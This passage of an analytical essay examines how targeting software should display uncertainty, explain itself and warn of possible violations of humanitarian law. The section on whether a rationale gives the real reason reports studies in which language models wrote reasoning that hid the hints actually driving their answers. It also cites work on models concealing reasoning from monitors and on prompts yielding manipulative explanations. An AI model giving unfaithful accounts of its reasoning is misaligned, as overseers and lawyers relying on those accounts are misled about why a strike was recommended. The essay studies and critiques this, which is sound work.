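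| | 1 in 100 is military | Half are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 4,500 |
| False alerts | 495 | 250 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 95% |
| Military vehicles among those not flagged | 10 of 9,415 | 500 of 5,250 |

The classifier is the same in both places. In the town, as in the earlier example of 1,000 fighters among 99,000 civilians, false alerts outnumber correct ones because civilians are so numerous. In general, if d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of vehicles that are military (the base rate), then:

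share of alerts that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

A supplier could honestly describe this classifier as "90 per cent accurate" because it detects 90 per cent of military vehicles. An operator who sees that phrase beside an alert will probably think the vehicle is 90 per cent likely to be military, when in the town the likelihood is 15 per cent. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99 per cent of the town's 10,000 vehicles. This classifier is right about 9,495 of them, or 95 per cent, but 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong.

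The display should therefore show how often alerts are right in the current area and the base rate this figure assumes: "About 15 of every 100 vehicles flagged here are military, if 1 vehicle in 100 is military." Someone has to estimate the base rate, and the figure depends heavily on it. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 is military, fewer than 2 per cent of alerts are right, and if 1 in 10 is, two thirds are. If nobody knows the base rate, the display should show the range of possible figures. A force can narrow this range by checking a random sample of alerts against better evidence, but it should not count a vehicle as military because it struck it, since that assumes the alert was right.

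Gardony et al. recommend frequencies such as "15 of every 100" over percentages such as "15 per cent" because frequencies communicate uncertainty better, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. They also describe the hypothetical outcome plot, a series of animated frames that each show one possible outcome drawn at random. For the wedding hall that may or may not hold a hundred guests, about nine frames in ten would show an empty hall and the rest would show a full one. A commander who watched them would be unlikely to mistake the forecast for a prediction of ten casualties.

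Operators also bring their own expectations. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian military research, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was hostile. Before some patrols they read a description of a general threat. On those patrols they reported more hostile soldiers and mistook friendly and neutral figures for enemies slightly more often, though the second effect was marginal. A briefing may thus act as an unofficial base rate that influences operators' judgement alongside the figure on the screen.

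A second source can raise the odds that a vehicle is military if its errors are independent of the first source's. In the example above, each alert multiplies those odds by 18 (90 ÷ 5). In the town, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99 after one alert, which is the 15 per cent in the table. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, the odds become 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent. But if two programs have analysed the same blurred image, they are likely to make the same mistake, so the second alert adds almost no information.

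### What a single percentage leaves out

A system might rate a vehicle "fifty per cent military" because two good sources contradict each other, because a clear picture shows a type of lorry that both soldiers and farmers use, or because the software has hardly any evidence. The operator should examine the conflict in the first case, watch what the driver does in the second and send a sensor in the third.

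Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that an automated identification system must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. A transferable belief model can do this because it can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. An ordinary classifier with no useful evidence may give "military 50, civilian 50", whereas a belief model can give "military 10, civilian 10, undecided 80". The undecided share lets the operator see that the system lacks evidence, rather than assume that the evidence is evenly balanced.

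DST Group, the Australian defence department's research organisation, lists 11 kinds of uncertainty. They include whether the information is complete, whether its parts agree, how reliable its source is, how long ago the event occurred and who handled the report. A classifier's percentage usually measures none of these. If an image is a month old, the software may be right to report 98 per cent confidence that it shows a lorry, even though the lorry left three weeks ago. The screen should show the confidence of the identification and the age of the evidence separately, since multiplying them into one score would hide which of them is the problem.

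### Experiments with a rifle-mounted aid

Canadian researchers tested whether people use information about a system's reliability. Their experiments simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

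Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and one friend in five has a broken transponder. Forty friends reply. Of the 60 people who do not, 10 are friends, so five in six are enemies. If 40 civilians without transponders are also present, 100 people fail to reply, and only half of them are enemies.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants do a simulated shooting task with and without the aid, and varied how reliable it was. They told half of the participants the true reliability. To separate skill from caution, they used signal detection theory, which draws two measures from the rate of shooting enemies and the rate of shooting friends. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes the two, and response bias is how ready the person is to shoot. The best bias can be calculated from the mix of people and the cost of each error. If correct decisions carry no extra reward,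 a person should shoot only when the visual evidence favours "enemy" by more than this ratio:

(friends ÷ enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy)

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, the ratio for the 60 people who did not reply is (10 ÷ 50) × 10, or 2 to 1. Counting the 40 civilians with the friends raises it to 10 to 1. Someone who shoots more readily than the ratio justifies is giving too much weight to the lack of a reply. Researchers can assign points to these errors in a laboratory game, but IHL presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian and doesn't let soldiers weigh the errors however suits them.

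Participants who were told the aid's true reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to estimate it from practice, which they found difficult. According to Bryant, people trusted the aid more when they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it, but their belief in its reliability was only weakly related to how much they relied on it.

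Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then tested ways of displaying reliability. One design used a pie chart, and another used a mesh that became patchier as reliability fell. The researchers also compared an integrated display, in which the same symbol showed identity and reliability, with one that showed them in separate places. People relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated display, and they distinguished enemies from friends better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a follow-up test with still scenes, the mesh was better only when reliability was lower.

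Both experiments suggest that designers should show doubt in the symbol itself, for example with a broken outline. A solid red outline with "62%" in a corner shows the identification and the doubt separately. However, the participants were telling friendly soldiers from enemy soldiers, and civilians are harder to identify because the aid has nothing to detect. In another experiment in the same programme, participants shot more friends when friends might carry a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. Armed guards at a clinic create the same kind of confusion for anyone who treats a rifle as the mark of a fighter.

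### Kinds of explanation

A percentage doesn't show why the system made the identification. The table compares five ways to explain it, using invented examples about the warehouse beside the clinic.

| Explanation | Example | What the operator can discover | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source evidence with provenance | Three images of the crates, each with its time, sensor and analyst | Whether the evidence is recent and supports the label | Several items may come from one original |
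| Highlighted features | An outline around the part of the image that most affected the score | That the software reacted to a tarpaulin | The outline can look sensible when the inference is wrong |
| Counter-evidence | "Nurses carried two crates to the clinic at 09:10" | A specific reason for doubt | An empty list can look like clearance |
| Alternatives | "Mortar shells 55%, medicines 30%, other 15%" | Which other possibility to check | The true answer may be missing |
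| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the warehouse supplies a mortar team | How the facts are supposed to fit together | Good prose can cover a gap in the evidence |

Highlighting helps most when the operator is already an expert. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct a simulated sector while the display marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it. The controllers saw that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which they called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could diagnose the mistake because they knew from experience what a dangerous gap looks like.

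An operator who shares the software's mistaken assumption gets no such help. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl describes software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability whose movements were not in its training data. She warns that such errors will probably go unnoticed when they match what the decision-maker already expects. If the operator also finds uneven steps suspicious, highlighting them on the screen makes the wrong label more convincing. Showing counter-evidence, such as a crutch in an earlier frame, would be more useful.

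Source evidence is the strongest candidate for the first screen because it lets the operator judge the target without first accepting the software's argument, and two people with different expertise can examine it separately. Showing alternatives beside it helps the operator decide what to look for. For example, an operator who sees "medicines 30%" has a reason to find out where the crates go next. All this takes screen space and time, and Puscas cautions that dashboards meant to explain AI add their own complexity, which can compromise human control.

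### Chen's transparency model

The most widely used framework for deciding what a military system should disclose comes from Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's levels of situational awareness to the question of what people need to know about an intelligent agent, meaning software that plans or acts with some independence. Their model also has three levels:

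1. The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. The outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of those predictions.

For the warehouse, the first level would show the proposal to strike at 14:00. The second would show the evidence that the shells are there and the rule that the clinic's wall must survive. The third would show the chance of destroying the shells and the range of expected casualties.

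Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues allow designers to leave one out. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. This is reasonable for a robot choosing a route but risky for an attack, because a doubt about what the target is would normally appear in the reasoning. A prediction that "the strike will destroy the target" can be correct even if the target is a clinic.

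Under this model, an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less, so greater trust is not the goal. Chen and colleagues count it as a success when the operator accepts a correct recommendation, or rejects a wrong one and replaces it with something better. They also identify a failure that simpler schemes overlook, in which the operator rightly rejects the recommendation but then makes another mistake. For example, an operator might refuse to strike the warehouse but move the aim point to a house with a family inside.

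Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which disclosed progressively more of the model. In three of every eight missions the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted its advice would have been right in the other five.

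Participants performed better as the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. This is encouraging for targeting, where the deciding fact, such as a notification from an aid agency, may also be missing from the software's calculation. But participants had the outside information in front of them, so the result doesn't show that anyone would catch an error when the necessary fact is in a different database, as in Minab.

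Trust also rose with transparency, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level, so the increase is not obviously good by the model's own standard. Participants may have trusted the agent more because they could now tell when to overrule it, which would fit their better performance, but a trust rating can't distinguish this from being impressed by a fuller display. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two further tests of the model, which also found benefits for performance. Trust rose with more disclosure up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. This is roughly the result one would want, since information about uncertainty is meant to give people reasons for caution.

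van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments from safety-critical fields. The general trend favoured transparency, with better situational awareness and performance and no added mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task and with how well designers had fitted the extra information into the main display. Van de Merwe's later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found the same pattern with systems that help ships avoid collisions: transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

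*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. Understanding is more valuable than trust to an operator trying to recognise an unlawful strike.

### Explanations that increase misplaced trust

Experiments often measure how frequently people agree with the software, but agreement rises whether people accept more good advice or more bad advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who protect drones from cyberattacks, separates the two by measuring how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. If operators correctly identify 20 ambulances,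 the software calls them all military lorries, and the operators keep their answer in 12 cases, the second figure is 60 per cent. This second figure matters most for protecting civilians, and an explanation that lowers it is dangerous even if users like it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations from language models, taken alone, made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or the explanation visibly contradicted itself. Participants could check a source or notice a contradiction, but a smooth explanation gave them no similar reason to doubt the answer.

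The same review describes a test of three remedies for overreliance, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. One remedy was a permanent disclaimer about relying on the software, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third gave advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but so would distrusting every answer, and the remedies generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, participants became more confident after a bad decision. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" on a targeting screen is therefore likely to achieve little.

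Other results are more favourable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports conflicting results from earlier research on explanations and reliance, but notes evidence that explaining uncertainty can draw attention to inconsistencies and so reduce overreliance. In medicine, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had specialists mark brief awakenings in recordings of sleep. On a measure that combines missed and false events, they scored on average 18 per cent better with transparent software than with software that gave no reasons, and about 30 per cent better when they used the software for quality control. Transparency made no significant difference when the researchers compared only the total number of awakenings. Perhaps a reviewer who has already formed a view gets more from an explanation than one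 who starts with the machine's answer, which would be a reason to let a legal adviser look at the evidence before seeing the system's recommendation.

How a system presents itself also affects how readily operators follow it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid. Participants were readier to follow it when it was described as an expert and showed high confidence. That response is sensible if the confidence is well calibrated, but if it is poorly calibrated, as it was in the Air Force system in 2021, the same display makes the error worse.

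Language models also let operators converse with the system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated language-model advisers as more persuasive and more reliable than human ones. The benefit of arguing for the truth was clearest for human persuaders, while a record of being helpful made only the language model more persuasive. Of the participants who had dealt with the language model, 94 per cent correctly identified it as an AI system, so labelling its text as machine-written would have given most of them no new information. The finding about past helpfulness is a problem for a targeting cell because, after months of good summaries, the first badly wrong one will reach readers who have learned to accept them.

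### Legal justifications written by software

These results matter more if a language model writes the case for a strike. Military Times names no source for its claim that Claude does this within Maven. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026), cites several people familiar with American operations for a narrower claim, that Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets. It does not mention legal drafting. Legal drafting is the least well supported of the tasks attributed to Claude, and no draft is public. Still, it is easy to ask a language model to summarise a file and argue from it, and any force with too few lawyers will be tempted to do so.

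Ranking targets by strategic importance raises a legal difficulty because the list reflects military advantage but leaves out expected civilian harm. A warehouse at the top of the list would stay there even if a bus full of casualties arrived at the clinic next door. Operators need to see what the ranking measures and whether the first target scores far above the tenth or only slightly above it.

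Suppose the software then drafts this: "The warehouse stores mortar shells and is a military objective under Article 52. Expected collateral damage is low and proportionate to the advantage." The draft sounds like a lawyer's, but it omits the dates and doubts that would have prompted a question. The claim that the warehouse "stores" shells relies on video from Monday, and a lorry left on Wednesday, so the shells may be gone. The "low" estimate may come from a table of average night-time occupancy and a model of the bomb that ignores the shells. The draft also calls the damage "proportionate", which is a judgement the commander is supposed to make.

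Drafts written by software could protect civilians if they have good sources and the alternative is no written reasoning at all. At ten minutes each, writing up 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in Iran, would take about 167 hours, or a full 24 hours of work for each of seven lawyers. Software can apply the same checklist to every target, and it might find a notification about a clinic that an exhausted adviser would miss.

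Software told to justify a strike will collect reasons for it, leaving the lawyer to correct a text that assumes the attack is lawful rather than decide whether it is. The instruction can also change the tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used three prompts to obtain neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of a model's predictions. Text analysis confirmed that the explanations differed, with exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version. Readers therefore cannot judge how strong the evidence is from how forcefully an explanation is worded.

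A safer instruction would be to list the facts for and against each legal requirement, give a dated source for each fact, and leave the conclusion blank. For the warehouse, the entry under "military use" would read "crates seen Monday; lorry left Wednesday, contents unknown", and the software would mark any sentence it found no source for. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander could answer that question far better with the second document than with the first.

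### Whether the rationale gives the real reason

A lawyer who reads the draft may think it explains why the software ranked the warehouse first. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can be plausible, and even true in every detail, without being faithful.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues steered two early language models towards wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, either with examples in which the right answer was always A or with a remark that the user thought a particular answer was correct. The remark had the larger effect and lowered one model's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by about 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern in the examples or the user's remark.

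Researchers at Anthropic used the same approach in 2025 with models that reason in writing before they answer. They inserted hints into the questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so longer reasoning was not a sign that the model had disclosed what influenced its answer. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

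Written reasoning can still be informative. A 2025 Google DeepMind study found that when a task was too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the model struggled to conceal what it was doing from a monitor. This supports reading the intermediate steps of a difficult analysis, but gives less support to relying on a justification written after the ranking. In a system like Maven, which combines many programs, one program might produce the score and another the justification. The second program would then have no access to the reasons for the score and could only offer a plausible guess.

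A justification written after the software has selected a target can be legally sound. Human lawyers also write justifications afterwards, and a court asks whether the target was lawful, whatever first drew attention to it. If independent evidence proves that a warehouse holds shells, it hardly matters to the legal argument that the software selected the building for the colour of its roof. But the real reason matters a great deal for the next target, because the software will nominate other buildings with the same roof, and a language model can find something suspicious in the file on each of them.

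A force can test whether the stated rationale reflects the basis of the score by changing the file. Suppose the rationale for ranking a warehouse first relies on an intercepted message about a delivery of shells. Analysts delete the message and run the ranking again. If the warehouse stays first with the same score, the message did not put it there. They can also add a record that the building is a pharmacy and see whether the ranking changes or only the rationale. The test takes a few minutes if the software allows it, and it needs no access to the model's internal workings. Until a force has run such tests, a heading such as "possible arguments, not the basis of the score" would describe the text more accurately than "reason for recommendation".

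## Warning of a possible violation

A team with hundreds of targets to approve can't study the explanation for each one, so software can also interrupt operators when something suggests that a strike may be unlawful. It can do this well for some facts, such as the distance to a listed hospital, but it cannot do it for legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm would be excessive.

### What software can check

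If the target is the warehouse 30 metres from the clinic, a program that checks for listed sites measures the distance from the aim point to the clinic's nearest edge and compares it with the weapon's reach. That reach should include how far the bomb may land from its aim point. If the bomb damages buildings up to 25 metres away and may land 10 metres off, the damage could extend 35 metres from the aim point, so the program should raise a warning.

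The table shows what this check and four others can establish. The warnings are invented.

| Check | What the software can establish | What it leaves open | Example warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed site | The weapon's effects reach a recorded site | Whether the record is right, and what is missing from the list | "Clinic within 35 m, list of 3 March" |
| Old evidence | The date of the latest evidence about the building's function | Whether the function has changed since | "Function last confirmed in 2013" |
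| Protective emblem | Part of an image resembles an emblem | Whether it is genuine, and whether protection still applies | "Possible red crescent on roof" |
| Person entering | Something that looks like a person crossed a boundary | Who the person is | "New person in blast area, 01:50" |
| Contradictory records | Two entries give different functions | Which entry is correct | "Barracks (2015), clinic (2024)" |

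The checks on distance and age need only arithmetic, so they are as accurate as the records they use. Detecting emblems and people requires image recognition, which adds errors. Contradictions between two databases are easy to find when both have a field for a building's function, but harder to find when one has an analyst's typed remarks instead. If the databases are not connected, as with the 2019 remarks about the school in Minab, no program can compare them.

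*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, recommends software that monitors the people around a target, because forces can fixate on the target. It also suggests that software could recognise protected symbols and alert the operator or the chain of command.

Sensor data alone cannot establish whether harm would be excessive, because that depends on how much the military advantage is worth. The same applies to loss of protection, since a camera cannot show why armed men have entered a clinic.

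Software can still check facts that these judgements depend on. If planners have marked the clinic as no longer protected, but the file has no record of the warning that Article 13 of the 1977 Protocol requires, a program can flag the gap. It can also show that a bus has just arrived at the clinic, where the commander expected eight people when approving the strike. The commander then has to judge proportionality again with the new number.

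### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to go further is the ethical governor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it with US Army funding in the late 2000s and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that releases the weapon.

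When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "target is inside the permitted zone" or "target is near a medical facility".
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack in the mission's orders. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even if the attack would be permissible.
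4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage.
5. It compares that damage with the most that the target's importance allows, and permits the attack only if the damage is within the limit.

If the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible, so that a commander or the robot's planning software can look for an alternative.

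Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike under a rule against attacking near cultural landmarks. The rule is simpler and stricter than the law, since the 1977 Protocol has no general ban on attacking fighters near a cultural site.

In another scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this because the researchers had given the convoy an importance of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and their table permitted low collateral damage at that level and even high damage at level 5. The team called these values hypothetical. The governor therefore applied a judgement about proportionality that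 people had made when they filled in the table, before anyone knew about the taxi.

The demonstrations show that the program can follow its rules, but not that it would work in a war, because the simulation identified the fighters, the cemetery and the taxi for the program. Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually distinguish targets accurately enough.

### The responsibility adviser

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", that explains to the operator what the robot may do and requires someone to accept responsibility before the mission.

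The operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of their last training, which the program checks with a server. After the operator selects a mission, the program displays the obligations to use force one at a time in plain language, each with a box to tick, related cases from the news and the laws that applied to those cases. The program then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator must also accept. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility.

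If an operator wants to fire despite a prohibition during the mission, the design requires them to read and tick off each rule the attack may violate. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also enter a code. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. If the operator controls the weapon directly, the first pull of the trigger only produces a warning, and the second pull fires the weapon. The operator can stop the robot from firing without involving a second person or giving an explanation.

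The same override signal reverses whatever the governor has decided, so it turns "do not fire" into "fire" and "fire" into "do not fire". If an operator tried to stop the weapon by overriding permission to fire just as the governor withdrew that permission, the override would release the weapon if a second person were not also required. A separate control that can only stop the weapon would avoid this danger.

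Arkin and colleagues tested the adviser by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user in two scenarios. One was the cemetery, and the other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three men who were planting a bomb and was then instructed to kill the one who was wounded. The adviser displayed the relevant rules both times. A buyer would need to know whether advised users obey the law more often than unadvised ones, and the researchers planned further experiments to test this.

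Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he hoped the messages to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. He also said he had received little or no feedback on whether the Pentagon would use the design.

### A narrower block

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor is designed to do too much. They call it "maximally just" because it is meant to work out everything permissible, including what is proportionate. They warn that such complex reasoning could introduce fatal errors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) adds that a maximally just system may not provide the human judgements that IHL requires.

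Their alternative, "minimally just" AI, would never propose an attack. People would choose the target through the normal process, and the weapon would carry a short list of fixed prohibitions. The weapon would look for protective symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender near the target. If it found one that the planners had not expected, it would abort the strike and log the reason.

The block applies only when the emblem is unexpected. If the planners know about a red cross on the building and have decided that the clinic has lost its protection, the weapon does not block the strike, so it does not interfere with a lawful decision. But a mistake in the file, such as a false record that the clinic is abandoned, can also switch the safeguard off.

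An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already unlawful, and that checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross would help expose the fraud. An enemy might also alter a real emblem so that software fails to recognise it. In one experiment they describe, researchers put markings that looked like wear on stop signs, and a classifier classified every one as a speed limit sign. Another team found that software which first locates a sign in the whole scene still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz suggest publishing images and code so that other researchers can look for such weaknesses, and concede that more research is necessary.

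The proposal for a minimally just weapon reports no test of one, and the weapon's coverage would be limited. It could have helped at Kunduz if someone had loaded the hospital's correct location, and at Minab only if the school was on its list.

Protective emblems could become easier for machines to detect. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) point out that the operator of a long-range weapon may be unable to see an emblem at the point of impact. They propose an emblem that works at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to make misuse harder. A weapon that detected it could destroy itself in flight or prompt a person to abort the strike.

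### Athena AI and the evidence from cadets

The Australian system Athena AI applies a similar idea to the operator's screen. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes its development. Bornstein co-founded the company that makes Athena AI, so the paper is partly the developer's own account.

Athena uses image recognition to find non-combatants, protective symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that the person or object may not be a lawful target. It also displays its confidence level and the probability of blast damage. The designers began with a former military legal officer's scenarios about difficult decisions made with limited intelligence. Lawyers, ethicists and human factors specialists then helped turn the rules into a 70-page framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the software's performance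 and changes in the law.

The evidence that Athena improves decisions is thin. A company sheet from Athena AI (2023) lists independent reviews by Deakin University and DST Group, but that does not show what the reviews found. In an interview in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein said DST Group had tested Athena with soldiers who direct air strikes, in an exercise where civilians and protected persons changed roles. He said decisions were faster and more lawful, but gave no figures.

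Published experiments with imitation labels were less encouraging. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked Australian officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues. Each cadet watched 12 clips of a person approaching with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. The researchers had added labels like Athena's to some clips, and some of the labels were wrong.

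The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the pictures had been too clear, so they repeated the experiment with darker, blurred clips. The share of correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. The first round had 54 cadets and the second only 27, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

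Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the pictures were clear but the labels were wrong, cadets chose correctly 94 per cent of the time if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time if the person held an oddly shaped camera. They would therefore have shot about two in three people holding the camera. Cadets also remained confident when they were wrong.

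Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The labels also named what was in the picture and did not interrupt the cadets. A warning about a clinic the operator cannot see might have more influence, because it provides information the operator doesn't have. Neither the cadet experiments nor Bornstein's account measures the effect of such a warning.

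### Turning the law into formulas

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers aim to show that a program could carry out all the main legal tests in targeting. Their proposed architecture uses machine learning for perception and prediction and explicit rules to apply the law, so a reviewer can see which test an attack failed.

The software lists the possible attacks, predicts their results with probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and incidental harm. It learns to give these scores from examples that people have scored by hand. Each attack must then pass several filters. One checks treaty restrictions, and another checks the commander's goals. The remaining three use the scores:

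- *Choice of target*: if two attacks offer about the same advantage, choose the one with less harm.
- *Proportionality*: an attack is lawful only if harm ÷ advantage ≤ p, where p is a fixed limit.
- *Minimising harm*: choose the attack with the lowest harm ÷ advantage.

The software finally ranks the attacks that pass every filter by military advantage.

The rule for choosing between targets follows Article 57 closely and could make a useful prompt, such as "another store offers similar advantage with fewer people nearby". The proportionality rule is much weaker, because nobody knows what p should be. Suppose p is 0.55 and an attack has a harm score of 3. If the people who scored the examples would rate its advantage at 6, harm divided by advantage is 0.5 and the attack is lawful, but if they would rate it at 5, the ratio is 0.6 and the attack is unlawful. A one-point difference in their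 rating changes the result, yet the screen would show only "passed" or "failed".

The rule for minimising harm can select the more harmful attack because it compares ratios of harm to advantage. An attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.4, while one with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4 has a ratio of 0.5. The rule selects the first attack, which has twice the harm. A commander might lawfully make that choice if the extra advantage was necessary, but most people wouldn't expect it from a "harm minimisation" filter.

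Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers often describe assessments of advantage and harm as qualitative and subjective. Nobody has yet built or verified their framework, and they make no claims about its feasibility. Their formulas are most useful for showing which facts a legal test needs and when to repeat the test.

### The checks added to Maven

The checks that Palantir added to its Maven Smart System after the Minab strike seem more modest and practical. A person familiar with the work, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said the checks re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed".

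Such software could in principle have found the old label on the school, if it had had access to newer images or the analyst's remarks. The same person said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That claim comes from one unnamed source, without figures for how many anomalies were real, how many warnings were false or how many errors the software missed. Palantir denies responsibility for faulty intelligence, so it is also unclear who would answer for an error that the new checks miss.

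### Where to set the threshold

Whoever designs a warning system has to decide how much evidence should trigger a warning. Signal detection theory, which the Canadian researchers used to study decisions to shoot, gives a rule for this. It starts from the evidence ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among unlawful strikes than among lawful ones. The system should warn when:

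evidence ratio > (lawful strikes ÷ unlawful strikes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes, of which 10 would be unlawful. The odds against a violation are 99 to 1. If missing a violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1, and the system should warn whenever the evidence is more likely to appear with an unlawful strike than with a lawful one. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 5, so the evidence must be about five times as likely to appear with an unlawful strike.

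Suppose that 60 per cent of the unlawful strikes rely on images more than five years old, compared with 20 per cent of the lawful ones, which gives an evidence ratio of 3. An old image should therefore trigger a warning at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

The next table uses invented detection rates to show what happens to the same 1,000 strikes at three settings.

| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
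|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful strikes flagged | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Lawful strikes flagged | 297 (30%) | 99 (10%) | About 20 (2%) |
| Hours spent on false alarms, at 20 minutes each | 99 | 33 | About 7 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Unlawful strikes among those not flagged | 1 of 694 | 2 of 893 | 4 of 974 |

At the low threshold, staff spend 99 hours reviewing false alarms alone, the work of about 12 people on eight-hour shifts. Compared with the medium threshold, it catches one more unlawful strike and raises 198 more false alarms. The low threshold is worthwhile if an unlawful strike is more than 198 times as bad as a false alarm. When the strike might hit a school, the extra 66 hours of staff time are well worth it. But if a false alarm delays an attack on a mortar that is firing at a village, the harm goes beyond lost staff time.

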